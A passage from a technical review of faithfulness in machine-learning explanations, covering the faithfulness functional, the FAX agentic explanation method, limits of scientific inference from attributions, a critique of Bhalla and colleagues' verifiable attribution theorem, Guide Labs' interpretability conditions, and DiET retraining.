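If the measures can reverse each other, a developer could run several and report the flattering one. Shanklin and colleagues respond by separating the choices that go into a measure, so that people can argue about each of them. They write the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ as

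$$\text{Faith}(e)=\underset{\omega\sim\nu}{\mathcal{A}}\,\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

and call this the faithfulness functional. Its first part, $\nu$, determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original. The second, $\ell$, scores how favourable the model's response to each comparison is for the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores into one number. For infidelity, $\nu$ draws the perturbations, $\ell$ is the squared error with a minus sign, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the average. Comprehensiveness needs only one comparison, the input without the selected features, and $\ell$ is the drop in output.

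Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight published measures in this form, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations just as the original does. Some test whether the scores predict changes in the output. Others test whether disturbing the important features changes the output, or whether those features are enough to maintain it without the rest. The functional covers only tests that leave the model fixed, so a test that retrains the model needs more structure.

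They argue that the measures disagree because each tests a different claim about the model. All of them test that claim against the model's outputs, so they do not reflect rival ideas of what faithfulness is. Better measurement would not bring them together, because each defines its own quantity exactly. Whoever picks a measure therefore has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for, what the rules require it to disclose, and whom it is meant to help.

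In the example above, people can choose between comprehensiveness and sufficiency without knowing which is better in general. A developer who plans to crop the first mark out of every image should look at comprehensiveness. Its value of 0 means that cropping this mark alone will not change this prediction. An auditor who wants to know whether a single mark can produce a high score should look at sufficiency, because it measures what the first mark alone supplies, which is 0.6.

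The setting does not always determine which choice to make. In their case study of notices to rejected loan applicants, Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for some choices but competing considerations for others. Their framework also does not specify how small an error has to be, and a developer can still invent a justification after seeing the results. If the developer states the three parts before running the test, an auditor can hold them to what they stated. Sarpong and Commey ask for similar disclosure about attribution methods, including how the method represents a missing feature and what reference it uses.

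### Suggesting claims and testing them

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) propose treating post hoc explanations as hypotheses to test. Their method, FAX, is for systems in which a large language model runs explanation tools such as SHAP and turns their output into fluent prose, which sounds equally confident whether or not the tools were right. The language model splits its draft explanation into separate claims, marks those that rest only on unreliable tools or on its own background knowledge, and plans up to three tests for each. Each test must run the model being explained, usually on an edited input.

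One example, from the open-world computer game Crafter, is a draft explanation that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritising gathering iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX counts the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it. If the agent's behaviour changes as predicted, FAX keeps the claim. If the test is ambiguous, the final text must omit the claim or express the doubt.

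Kim and colleagues trained three agents with different goals and wrote 41 scenarios, each with a question about an agent's behaviour. To score an explanation, they had a language model derive five predictions from it, each about what the agent would do after a particular edit to the game. They then ran the agent from each edited state and calculated the share of correct predictions. FAX scored 0.46. The strongest competing method, a dashboard that shows the raw output of several tools, scored 0.20. FAX scored only 0.17 without its tests, and 0.18 when a general instruction to reflect on the draft replaced them. When Kim and colleagues scored these versions together on identical drafts, FAX beat the reflecting version by 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). So the improvement came from the testing stage, not from a second round of writing.

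The pipeline without tests still scored 0.99 for both fluency and relevance, a clear example of how plausibility can differ from faithfulness.

FAX's score of 0.46 means that more than half of the predictions drawn from its explanations were wrong, although Kim and colleagues caution that the figure is not the share of true statements. The predictions come from the explanation under test, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests. FAX may benefit from this because the scoring edits game states in much the same way as FAX does when it checks its claims. The evaluation also did not include an agent that could query the model equally often without targeting particular claims. FAX's tests of its own claims used more computation, about 38,700 tokens per question compared with 14,900 without them.

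Results were less impressive on three familiar tabular datasets, where guessing scores 0.5. A language model with no access to any explanation tool scored 0.74, ahead of FAX at 0.70, apparently because it could draw on general knowledge of what tends to predict diabetes or reoffending. Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. The language model without tools fell to 0.60 according to the paper's results table, or 0.68 according to its text, while FAX stayed at 0.71. A high score on the original task may therefore reflect general knowledge more than insight into the classifier.

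Tests like FAX's suit narrow claims about one input, where Rudin's argument is weakest. But the rule for refuting a claim is a form of comprehensiveness and has the same weakness. In the network with two hospital marks, a tester who removed the marks one at a time would reject both claims, and the final explanation would mention neither mark. The tester would catch this only by thinking to remove both marks together.

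### From the model to the world

Scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics use attributions to learn about the phenomenon a model predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this does not justify conclusions about the phenomenon, even when the model is very accurate and testing confirms that the attribution identifies exactly what the model relies on. Reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves how the phenomenon itself works, so improving reliability and faithfulness cannot establish that.

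DeGrave and colleagues studied neural networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the markers that show left and right. The researchers confirmed that the maps were correct by swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, which changed the prediction much more than swapping equally large patches chosen at random. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. But the maps displayed the markers in the same way as cloudy lung tissue, so a person had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to tell which was a sign of disease.

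In that case, outside data exposed the problem. Oh and Jin's second case is a shortcut that holds in every population anyone can test, and they suggest the way a patient lies or stands for the X-ray as an example. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on disease would then make identical predictions on all the available data, and more data of the same kind would not separate them. Researchers would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They could produce one on purpose, for instance by editing the disease into an image while keeping the posture fixed, but only if they already knew which change to the image amounts to disease. A faithful attribution would show which model relies on posture, but it could not show that posture is not part of the disease.

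The third case involves no shortcuts. Two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one computes its answers the way the phenomenon produces them. Reliability and faithfulness can be perfect for both. A scientist who happens to have the right model and believes its explanation has a true belief, but with the other model she would have had the same grounds for a false one.

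One reply is to build causal knowledge into the model, so that it can only represent mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that the model's explanation might then describe the world, but they point out that the developer supplied that structure and the model did not learn it. They still think explanations can be useful in science as a source of hypotheses. They draw on the same philosophical work on useful idealisations, including Páez's, as Hatherley and colleagues. Even a hypothesis needs support from outside the model, such as prior theory or an experiment that could refute it.

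Oh and Jin write about post hoc methods, but their reasoning applies equally to interpretable models. The asthma term in Caruana and colleagues' additive model described the model exactly, but it was not evidence that asthma protects anyone.

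## A formal definition of verifiable attributions

Every measure in the previous section replaces features with filler values. A sufficiency gap of 0.4 exactly describes a network's behavior with the filler in place, but it is informative about the original image only if the network handles the filler well. Bhalla and colleagues tried to define the models that do, and to prove that a removal test finds the right features in those models and fails in others.

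### When a removal test fails

Their example is the classifier for cows and camels from the first section. If a tester paints the sky grey and the probability of "camel" falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the network may have been using the sky, or the grey patch itself may have distorted the network's output.

The grey patch can distort a network's output because training shapes that output only on inputs like the training data. The network still returns probabilities for other inputs, but training did not select them. Suppose the sky's brightness in real photographs is always between 0.5 and 1, and the patch has a brightness of 0.3. One network ignores the sky entirely. Another ignores it above 0.5 but outputs 0.40 for anything darker. The two networks agree on every real photograph, and the sky affects none of those predictions. But the patch changes the second network's output to 0.40 without affecting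 the first.

The drop in the second network is real and should matter to an engineer who expects grey patches from a faulty camera, but it doesn't answer the question about ordinary photographs.

For language models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* lists zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks as common fillers, and argues that the measured effect reflects how the model extrapolates rather than what the feature does. This risk grows as the test inputs move further from real data. For example, if a selection covers 5% of the pixels, a sufficiency test gives the network an image that is 95% filler.

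An unchanged output can also mislead, as it did when a filler value of 1 reproduced the hospital marks that the tester was trying to remove.

Bhalla and colleagues consider two remedies. A tester could replace the sky with something natural, but that takes a large generative model, which may have its own biases and which nobody can interpret either. Or one could change the classifier so that erasing the sky makes no difference. They choose the second remedy, and their definitions set out the requirements for such a classifier.

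### The smallest mask that keeps the output

Let $f$ be a classifier that outputs a probability for each class, $x$ an input and $m$ a mask. A filler input $q$, the same size as $x$, comes from the replacement distribution $Q$. The tester combines the two inputs into

$$x_s(m,q)=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot q,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. Features with a 1 in the mask keep their own values, and the others take the filler's. The $(\epsilon,Q)$-feature attribution is then

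$$m(f,x,Q)=\underset{m'}{\arg\min}\;\|m'\|_0\quad\text{such that}\quad\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q}\,\big\|f(x_s(m',q))-f(x)\big\|_1\le\epsilon.$$

The first term, $\|m'\|_0$, counts the ones in the mask. The term with subscript 1 adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so a two-class model that moves from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.85 and 0.15 has changed by 0.10. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this change over draws of the filler, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The attribution is therefore the smallest selection of features that keeps the average change in the output within $\epsilon$ when filler replaces everything else.

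$Q$ must be independent of both the input and its label. Replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour, a common practice, is a special case in which the filler drawn from $Q$ is always the same. The smallest mask may not be unique, as in the example of the network with two hospital marks.

This requirement limits only the average change in the prediction, so some fillers can still change it a lot. With $\epsilon=0.1$, one filler in twenty could completely flip a fully confident prediction, because a complete flip counts as a change of 2. A sufficient reason, which a later section covers, is stricter because it has to fix the prediction for every value the other features could take.

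Bhalla and colleagues also claim that this attribution belongs to the family of local approximations that Han and colleagues described. The function to approximate equals 1 for masks that keep the output within $\epsilon$ and 0 for all others, and the approximation is a linear model whose weights are each 0 or 1. Bhalla and colleagues state that the smallest mask reduces the error to zero. This is true when one feature alone determines whether the output stays within $\epsilon$, but the smallest mask is not always even the best fit of this kind. Suppose the output stays within $\epsilon$ only if the tester keeps both of two features. The smallest mask then keeps both, so both weights are 1. This linear model outputs 2 where the target is 1, and its average squared error over the four possible masks is 3/4. With both weights at 0, the error is only 1/4.

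The choice of $Q$ matters a great deal. If a filler confuses the network, replacing even a few features changes the output, and the smallest acceptable mask becomes large. One could search for the $Q$ that suits a given network best, but the search would cover every possible distribution over images, and for a fragile network no $Q$ may work. Bhalla and colleagues therefore turn the problem round by fixing $Q$ and looking for models that suit it. Their class $\mathcal{F}_v(Q)$ contains every model $f$ for which

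$$Q=\underset{Q'}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|m(f,x,Q')\|_0.$$

A model belongs to the class if no other replacement distribution gives it smaller masks on average over the inputs. The July 2023 version calls such models $Q$-verifiable, and the later version calls them $Q$-robust. Robustness here means that completely replacing the unimportant features has little effect, whereas it usually means that small changes to any feature have little effect. For example, replacing the sky in a photo should have little effect on the output of a camel classifier in the class, but replacing the camel may change it.

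Membership depends only on how fillers compare with one another, so a model can qualify even if it is useless. For example, a model that gives the same probabilities for every input has an empty mask under every $Q$, so all choices of $Q$ tie and the model always qualifies.

### Signal and distractor

The definitions so far do not say which mask is correct. For that, Bhalla and colleagues divide each input into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. A dataset has such a decomposition if every input has a mask $m(x)$ with

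$$p\big(y\mid x\odot m(x)\big)=p(y\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p\big(y\mid x\odot(1-m(x))\big)=p(y),$$

and $m(x)$ is the smallest mask that meets both conditions. The equation on the left means that the kept features are as informative about the label $y$ as the whole input. The equation on the right means that someone who saw only the discarded features could do no better than guess from how common each label is. These probabilities must treat the selection as fixed. Otherwise a mask could give the label away by its shape, for instance by being empty for camels and full for cows.

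The signal includes spurious features that predict the label in the data. If most photographs of camels contain sand, for example, the sand is part of the signal, just as the hump is.

The correct mask therefore depends only on the dataset, not on any model. Bhalla and colleagues justify this by arguing that a feature without information about the label cannot help a model predict the label, so an attribution should never mark it as important. This is reasonable for an ideal predictor, but a trained network can respond to a feature that carries no information, through overfitting or because training never discouraged it. An attribution that picks out such a feature would be wrong under this definition even though it describes the network correctly.

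Some mask always meets the two conditions, because a mask that keeps the whole input does. Such a mask is useless as an attribution, and Bhalla and colleagues accept that their approach does not apply when the whole input is signal. Nobody knows the decomposition for natural photographs, so they test their method on partly artificial datasets in which they planted the signal themselves.

Redundant features cause a different difficulty. Suppose two marks on an X-ray always agree with the label. Either one is enough to predict it, but discarding the other puts an informative feature in the distractor. The correct mask must therefore keep both, while the smallest mask that preserves the prediction keeps only one. Bhalla and colleagues call a signal non-redundant when the condition on the kept features is enough by itself to find the correct mask, and they restrict their theorem to datasets with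 such signals.

That restriction is severe for medical images. Zech and colleagues found that, in an average NIH radiograph, most regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The theorem therefore does not apply to that task.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal predictor, an ideal model that outputs the true probability of each label given the input. If this predictor belongs to $\mathcal{F}_v(Q)$ and the dataset has a non-redundant signal, its $(\epsilon,Q)$-feature attributions are the correct masks.

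The proof begins with an ideal filler, drawn from the distribution of the distractors. For camels, this means replacing one photograph's sky with the sky from another. Bhalla and colleagues observe that the result still looks like real data, so the optimal predictor still outputs true probabilities for it. A mask therefore preserves the output if and only if the kept features are as informative as the whole input. By non-redundancy, the smallest such mask is the correct one.

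The next step extends this to any other $Q$ for which the predictor qualifies. By the definition of the class, $Q$ gives the smallest masks on average, and by the previous step, the ideal filler does too. According to the proof, the two sets of masks must therefore be the same, so $Q$ also recovers the correct ones.

Bhalla and colleagues add a corollary that for any model outside the class, some other distribution gives smaller masks than $Q$ does. They take this as a sign that the masks under $Q$ are wrong. They also require the predictor to be optimal, because a weaker model may have missed part of the signal, and its masks will then omit that part. In practice, they expect accurate models to come close to optimal.

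The definition does not fully support the step about real-looking data. A distractor has to be independent of the label, but it may still depend on other aspects of the signal. For example, both the camel and the sky are dark at dusk. If a tester puts a noon sky behind a dusk camel, the label is as clear as before, but the combination may never occur in the data. If it never does, the predictor's optimality does not determine its output for that image.

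### A test with two features

A much simpler dataset exposes a more serious problem. Let the label be −1 or +1 with equal probability. The feature $x_1$ equals the label, and $x_2$ is an independent fair coin toss, also −1 or +1. The correct mask keeps $x_1$ and discards $x_2$ for every input, and the signal is non-redundant. A predictor that uses only $x_1$ is always correct. Set $\epsilon=0$, which allows no change in the output.

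Now let $Q$ always supply the filler (+1, +1). A positive input has a mask of size 0, because the predictor gives the same answer for pure filler. A negative input has a mask of size 1, because it must keep $x_1$. Each case covers half the inputs, so the mean mask size is 1/2. No other $Q$ can improve on this, because the predictor cannot be certain of both labels on pure filler, so at least half the inputs must keep a feature.

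| What $Q$ supplies | Mask for positive inputs | Mask for negative inputs | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|
| always (+1, +1) | empty | $x_1$ | 1/2 |
| always (−1, −1) | $x_1$ | empty | 1/2 |
| a random input from the dataset | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 1 |

The predictor therefore qualifies for the constant filler (+1, +1), and the theorem implies that its masks are correct. But the mask is empty for every positive input, which is wrong. The paper's requirement does not exclude this filler, because a constant is independent of both the input and the label.

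The corollary fails on the same dataset. Random inputs from the dataset are a sensible filler here and give the correct mask every time. But their masks are larger than the constant filler's, so the predictor is outside their class, and the corollary wrongly implies that these masks must be incorrect.

Requiring $Q$ to be the only distribution with the smallest masks would make the theorem hold for this dataset, but only vacuously, because no $Q$ would qualify. The two constant fillers tie with each other and with any variant that changes only the second value, which the predictor ignores.

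The last step of the proof is wrong because it uses "smallest" in two senses. The ideal filler leads to the smallest masks that keep all the information about the label. The class definition selects the filler with the smallest masks of any kind, including masks that are small only because the filler restores the missing information.

The theorem therefore needs a further condition, for example that $Q$ carry no information about the label. This has to mean more than statistical independence, since a fixed filler is independent of the label but can still look like a clear case of one class. A stronger condition would be that the predictor's average output on pure filler equals the overall frequency of each label. The constant filler (+1, +1) fails this condition because it makes the predictor certain of a positive. Random inputs meet it because the predictor's output on them averages one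 half. If the definition of the class compares only fillers that meet the condition, every input in this dataset has to keep $x_1$, and the masks are correct. Showing that the condition is enough for other datasets would require a proof.

The same thing could easily happen with images. In one of their partly artificial datasets, Bhalla and colleagues placed a faint patch of noise at the top of every normal chest X-ray and none on the X-rays with pneumonia. Their network relied completely on the patch, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they put the patch on the pneumonia images instead. The network therefore classifies X-rays without the patch as pneumonia. A plain filler image has no patch either, so the network may well classify it as pneumonia too. If it does so as confidently as it classifies the real pneumonia images, the smallest mask for every pneumonia image is empty, even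 though the prediction depends on there being no patch anywhere along the top.

### From "verifiable" to "discriminative"

Bhalla and colleagues presented the earlier version, *Verifiable Feature Attributions*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2023. In its abstract, they focus on medicine and stress "our inability to verify" post hoc explanations. They describe a formal framework for verifiability and state that attributions from standard models "cannot be verified". They titled the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, and its abstract no longer mentions verification. In it, they try to explain why attributions highlight uninformative features, and they attribute this to black-box models not being robust to the removal of distractors. They renamed the retraining method to match, from Verifiability Tuning to Distractor Erasure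 Tuning.

The mathematics changed too. The earlier version describes each input as a signal and a distractor joined by a mask, and treats non-redundancy as part of the decomposition. In the NeurIPS version, non-redundancy is a separate condition, and the theorem explicitly requires the predictor to be Bayes-optimal. The earlier proof concludes that $Q$ must equal the distribution of distractors. If so, an optimal predictor could never be verifiable with a plain colour as filler, which is what Bhalla and colleagues use in practice. The later proof concludes only that the masks must match.

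The old vocabulary still appears in places, and its uses conflict. In the July abstract, Bhalla and colleagues call the explanations of inherently interpretable models "naturally faithful and verifiable". In an appendix to the NeurIPS version, they report that B-cos networks, which they class as inherently interpretable, are not robust to changes in the distractor and so "are not verifiable". Both statements can be true only if "verifiable" has two meanings. In the abstract, it seems to mean that people can check an explanation against the model's own computation, whereas in the appendix it means that the model passes removal tests.

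Neither version proves that attributions of standard models cannot be verified. Even the repaired theorem would cover only one way of selecting features, applied to an ideal predictor. Proving the July claim would require showing that ordinary trained networks fall outside the class for every usable filler, and that no other test could verify their attributions. Bhalla and colleagues argue plausibly that a standard network may react to filler, but the size of the reaction has to be measured. A claim about a stated replacement, such as the earlier one about the metal token, is also easy to verify in any network, because a tester can make the replacement and check the output.

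In their appendix, Bhalla and colleagues measured how much the filler alone changes a network's output. They had planted the signal in two of their datasets, so they could erase everything else and know that the attribution was correct. On a scale that runs up to 2, the outputs of the original, unmodified networks changed by an average of 0.107 on handwritten digits and 0.0032 on the X-rays with the noise patch. A removal test of a correct attribution would usually have given roughly the right result for these networks. However, both datasets have an obvious planted signal, and the filler was the average colour, which they chose because it would disturb the original networks least. Networks trained on natural images may react much more strongly.

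### The five conditions of Guide Labs

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue that advocates of interpretable models and advocates of post hoc explanations disagree mainly about how to ensure faithfulness, and they call for new paradigms. Lakkaraju had earlier co-written the paper on discriminative attributions. Madsen later worked on *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 Guide Labs paper that offers a different formal account.

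Guide Labs defines inherent interpretability through five conditions that a model's training or fine-tuning must bring about. Three concern cause and effect inside the model. Nativeness requires that the things an attribution scores, such as input tokens or concepts, take part in the computation that produces the output. A classifier trained afterwards to detect a concept in a network's internal state fails this condition, because the network may never use what the classifier detects.

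Agreement requires that the scores predict what an intervention will do. Let $\ell_y$ be the raw score for an output $y$, before the model converts it into a probability. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the change that a tester observes after an intervention, and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}_y$ is the change that follows from the attribution's scores alone, the condition is

$$\big|\Delta\ell_y-\widehat{\Delta\ell}_y\big|\le\xi$$

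for every intervention in a stated family, where $\xi$ is the tolerance. The single B-cos unit from an earlier section has nativeness without close agreement. Its first feature contributed 1.8, but setting that feature to 0 lowered the output by 2.44, so agreement holds for that intervention only if $\xi$ is at least 0.64.

Validity addresses out-of-distribution inputs by requiring that interventions produce states that occurred in training or that the training procedure explicitly prepared the model for. Guide Labs trains its language model to reconstruct random tokens hidden behind a special marker, so inputs with missing tokens are normal for the model. Edits to a concept must stay within the concept's normal range of values.

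The other two conditions concern how people understand the attribution. Interpretation requires each concept's description to be accurate. Coverage requires that the scored items together account for at least a stated fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and that the developer report the remainder. Guide Labs traces the failures of ordinary methods to particular conditions. Gradients violate agreement, while occlusion and SHAP with the usual fillers violate validity.

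A trained marker for missing features would also solve the problem in the two-feature dataset. A network trained to predict the label with $x_1$ missing learns to treat the marker as carrying no information about the label, and can do no better than give each label a probability of one half. Removing $x_1$ then changes the output for both positive and negative inputs, so the smallest mask keeps $x_1$ for both.

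However, the validity condition alone does not require such a marker. In that dataset, the filler (+1, +1) never creates an unfamiliar input, because all four combinations of the two features occur in training. An attribution that assigns zero scores to a positive input correctly predicts that replacing +1 with +1 will change nothing. It is faithful in the Guide Labs sense for that family of interventions, even though it is useless. Coverage might rule it out, since zero scores account for none of the prediction, but Guide Labs defines the unexplained remainder only for concepts.

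Agreement also depends on the family of interventions. Guide Labs scores an input token by the drop in $\ell_y$ when the marker for missing tokens replaces it, so agreement is automatic if the family contains only single-token removals. The attribution fails badly for pairs in the network with two hospital marks, where both marks score 0, which wrongly predicts that removing them together will have no effect.

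Guide Labs applies the label "inherently interpretable" more broadly than Rudin does. Its label is always relative to a type of question, a family of interventions and the two thresholds. A black box fine-tuned to handle missing features can qualify for questions about which inputs mattered, even if nobody can follow its computation. The retrained networks of Bhalla and colleagues may also qualify. A developer can make the conditions easier to meet by choosing a lenient $\xi$ or a narrow family of interventions.

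The two accounts differ most over what an attribution has to match. Bhalla and colleagues require it to match the information in the dataset, while Guide Labs requires it to match the behaviour of one particular model. Suppose two hospital marks always agree with the label, and two networks classify perfectly, one using only the first mark and the other using only the second. The dataset is the same for both networks, so the decomposition assigns them the same correct mask, which contains both marks. A removal test with suitable filler would select the first mark for one network and the second mark for the other. Guide Labs can count both of these attributions as faithful, but by the standard of the decomposition each is missing a feature. A hospital that plans to stop printing the first mark needs to know whether its network uses that mark.

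## Retraining black-box models so that their attributions can be tested

Developers can train a black box to cope with missing features instead of replacing it. They keep the architecture and try to keep the predictions while adjusting the weights until the filler values used in place of removed features stop distorting the output. This makes a removal test fairer, but the test examines a different network from the one the developers started with.

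### How the tuning works

Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET, formerly VerT), a method by Bhalla and colleagues, retrains image classifiers so that their attributions can be tested. It starts with a trained black box $f_b$ and modifies an exact copy, $f_v$. Each training image $x$ has a mask $m(x)$, which initially keeps the whole image. The goal is to find small masks and a network whose predictions change little when those masks are applied. Knowing either would make the other easier to find, but both are unknown at the start, so DiET alternates between updating the masks and updating the network.

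The definition in the previous section counts the ones in a mask and sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the change in output. Gradient descent cannot handle a count, so DiET lets mask entries take fractional values and turns the limit into a penalty. With the network fixed, it adjusts the masks to minimise

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|m(x)\|_1+\lambda_1\,\|f_v(x)-f_v(x_s)\|_1\Big],$$

where $x_s$ is the image with filler in place of whatever the mask discards. The first term adds up the mask entries and the second is the change in the class probabilities. The first term alone would empty every mask, and the second alone would give no reason to discard anything.

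DiET then rounds the masks to zeros and ones, holds them fixed, and adjusts the network's weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{train}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|f_v(x)-f_v(x_s)\|_1+\lambda_2\,\|f_b(x)-f_v(x)\|_1\Big].$$

The first term makes the copy give the same output with and without the filler. The second keeps the copy close to the original on unaltered images. Without it, a network that gave every image the same probabilities would have a loss of zero. Neither term uses the true labels.

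When a tester painted the sky grey, the classifier's probability of "camel" fell from 0.95 to 0.40, a total change of 1.10 across the two classes. Suppose the mask discards the sky, and after tuning the copy gives 0.94 with the real sky and 0.92 with the grey one. The first term, the change caused by painting the sky, is now 0.04, and the second, the copy's difference from the original classifier on the real image, is 0.02. A tester can therefore paint over the sky without changing the copy's prediction much.

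Rounding all the masks at once would make the optimisation unstable. DiET therefore makes the masks sparser in stages, an approach borrowed from pruning, in which developers delete a network's connections a few at a time. It can also use coarser masks, in which one entry covers a whole block of pixels. Larger blocks give tidier pictures but can discard informative pixels along with uninformative ones. A scaling factor of 8 worked best among those that Bhalla and colleagues compared.

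They set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 1. With these values, a mask that keeps more than two entries could never minimize $L_{\text{mask}}$ as written, because the loss of an empty mask is at most 2. Their code presumably rescales one of the terms.

### What the tuned networks did

Bhalla and colleagues tuned ResNet18 networks, a fairly small image architecture, on three datasets. In the first, Hard MNIST, each image shows a large handwritten digit somewhere on a coloured background, among smaller digits and patches of noise. The second is the previous section's chest X-rays with a faint planted patch. The third is a subset of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, sorted by hair colour (dark, blonde or grey), with glasses deliberately made more common among the dark-haired. The original networks all had test accuracy above 96%.

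Bhalla and colleagues knew which pixels contained the signal in the digits and X-rays. For each method, they took the same number of top-ranked pixels as there were signal pixels, then divided the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. FullGrad and Grad-CAM are gradient methods that also use a network's inner layers.

| Method | Overlap on Hard MNIST | Overlap on chest X-rays |
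|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 |

Since the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.461 means that about 63% of the chosen pixels lie on the digit, modestly more than the roughly 56% for FullGrad. On the X-rays, the figures are about 90% and 69%. The X-ray score can only describe the normal images, since the pneumonia images have no patch to find. The digit scores are probably too low, because Bhalla and colleagues count every pixel of the digit as signal. A network may recognise a 7 from part of it, and the smallest mask would then correctly leave out the rest.

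They also repeated the previous section's test, which masks everything except the known signal, on the tuned networks and on networks trained with input dropout (images with random parts missing). The table gives the average change in the outputs.

| Network | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned with DiET | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| Original | 0.107 | 0.0032 |
| Trained with input dropout | 0.167 | 0.0536 |

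DiET cut the disturbance on the digits by about three quarters, but there was hardly any to remove on the X-rays. Input dropout was worse than leaving the network unchanged, which is surprising because it is meant to make networks tolerate missing features. Bhalla and colleagues argue that random masks require a network to be robust to far too many different removals, while DiET makes it robust only to the masks it will use. Random masks also sometimes erase the digit itself.

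CelebA has no known signal, so they ranked the pixels by importance and masked them starting with either the most or the least important. The table gives the accuracy of the tuned network.

| Share of pixels masked | Least important first | Most important first | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.971 | 0.772 | 0.965 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 0.569 | 0.935 |
| 60% | 0.967 | 0.392 | 0.826 |
| 80% | 0.960 | 0.339 | 0.587 |

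The ranking is clearly informative. The network reaches an accuracy of 0.960 with only the top fifth of the pixels and 0.339 with only the bottom fifth, which is about the same as guessing among three equally common classes. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that, for the tuned networks, no pixels outside the highlighted regions contain information about the label. That goes too far if the regions are small, because the network still reaches 0.772 with the top fifth masked, so the rest contains plenty of information. This makes sense for hair, since any one lock is enough to show the colour. The test also measures only the information this network can use, and its training taught it to ignore whatever its masks discard.

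In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues warn that flaws in new arguments for faithfulness are hard to spot because the arguments are unfamiliar. Their example is methods that train one network to select features and another to predict from the selection, where the selecting network often learned to encode the prediction in its choice of features. DiET has no selecting network, but it trains the classifier on pictures in which the filler is one flat colour and the mask's outline is visible. The two losses don't prevent the classifier from learning that a mask in a certain position means grey hair. The overlap with the planted patch makes this unlikely for the X-rays, but there is no such check for CelebA.

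Another limitation is that every filler was a uniform colour. In training, the colour was drawn at random from around the dataset's average, and in testing it was the average itself. Bhalla and colleagues found similar results when they varied the spread of the training colours from a hundredth of the usual value to double, but the colours were always centred on the same average. The experiments therefore don't show how the tuned networks would respond to blurring or to a patch from another photograph.

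DiET also needs access to the original network and, normally, to its training data. On Hard MNIST, Bhalla and colleagues tried tuning a network on 1,500 unlabelled images it had not been trained on, instead of its 8,835 training images. With the least important 90% of pixels masked, accuracy was 0.962, compared with 0.977 after tuning on the full training set. With 95% masked, it was 0.937, compared with 0.966. So a small unlabelled sample may be enough, at least for digits. The researchers did not test DiET on a large dataset with many classes.

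### Whether the explanation still describes the original

The tuned networks gave the same prediction as the originals on 99.6% of the Hard MNIST images, 100% of the X-rays and 99.5% of the CelebA portraits. Bhalla and colleagues call this faithfulness to the original model, but it measures only how often the predictions match, and two networks can make the same prediction on every image for different reasons.

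Suppose two hospital marks always appear together or not at all, and the original network outputs their average, $f=(x_1+x_2)/2$. On real X-rays its output is always 1 or 0. Removing only the second mark lowers the output from 1 to 1/2, so a correct attribution has to include both. Suppose also that DiET discards the second mark as it makes the masks sparser, and the next step trains the copy to output 1 from the first mark alone. The finished copy agrees with the original on every real X-ray and passes the removal test. But the first mark is enough for the copy only because the tuning made it so, and it is not enough for the original.

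Bhalla and colleagues' results show that tuning changes more than the network's response to filler. When they added strong random noise to the Hard MNIST images, the tuned network classified 61% of them correctly and the original 17.6%. The two networks must have disagreed on at least 43% of the noisy images, even though they agreed almost perfectly on clean ones. On CelebA images with equally strong noise, the original did better, with 43.8% correct compared with 33.5% for the tuned network.

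They also used a 2019 technique from Heo and colleagues to train networks with misleading gradients. These networks classified as accurately as ordinary ones, but their gradients pointed to the top left corner of every image. FullGrad's overlap with the patch on the X-rays fell from 0.528 to 0.004. DiET's fell only from 0.821 to 0.631, and on the digits it barely changed. DiET searches for features by masking them, so it depends less on the gradient at a single point. But the tuning may also have removed some of the manipulation, since networks with equal accuracy can have very different gradients. An auditor who suspects a company of manipulating its network needs evidence about the original network rather than a repaired copy.

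Some evidence suggests that DiET's attributions also describe the original networks. They generally beat gradient-based attributions when Bhalla and colleagues tested both on those networks. In the X-ray experiment, moving the patch to the pneumonia images had already shown that the original network relied on the patch, so an attribution that highlights it is right about both networks. Without an independent test like this, the attribution is best treated as a hypothesis about the original network.

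If the hospital replaces its network with the tuned copy, the objection no longer applies to future patients, because the tested network also makes the predictions. But the hospital still could not use the copy to determine why the old network misdiagnosed someone last year.

### Removing words from text

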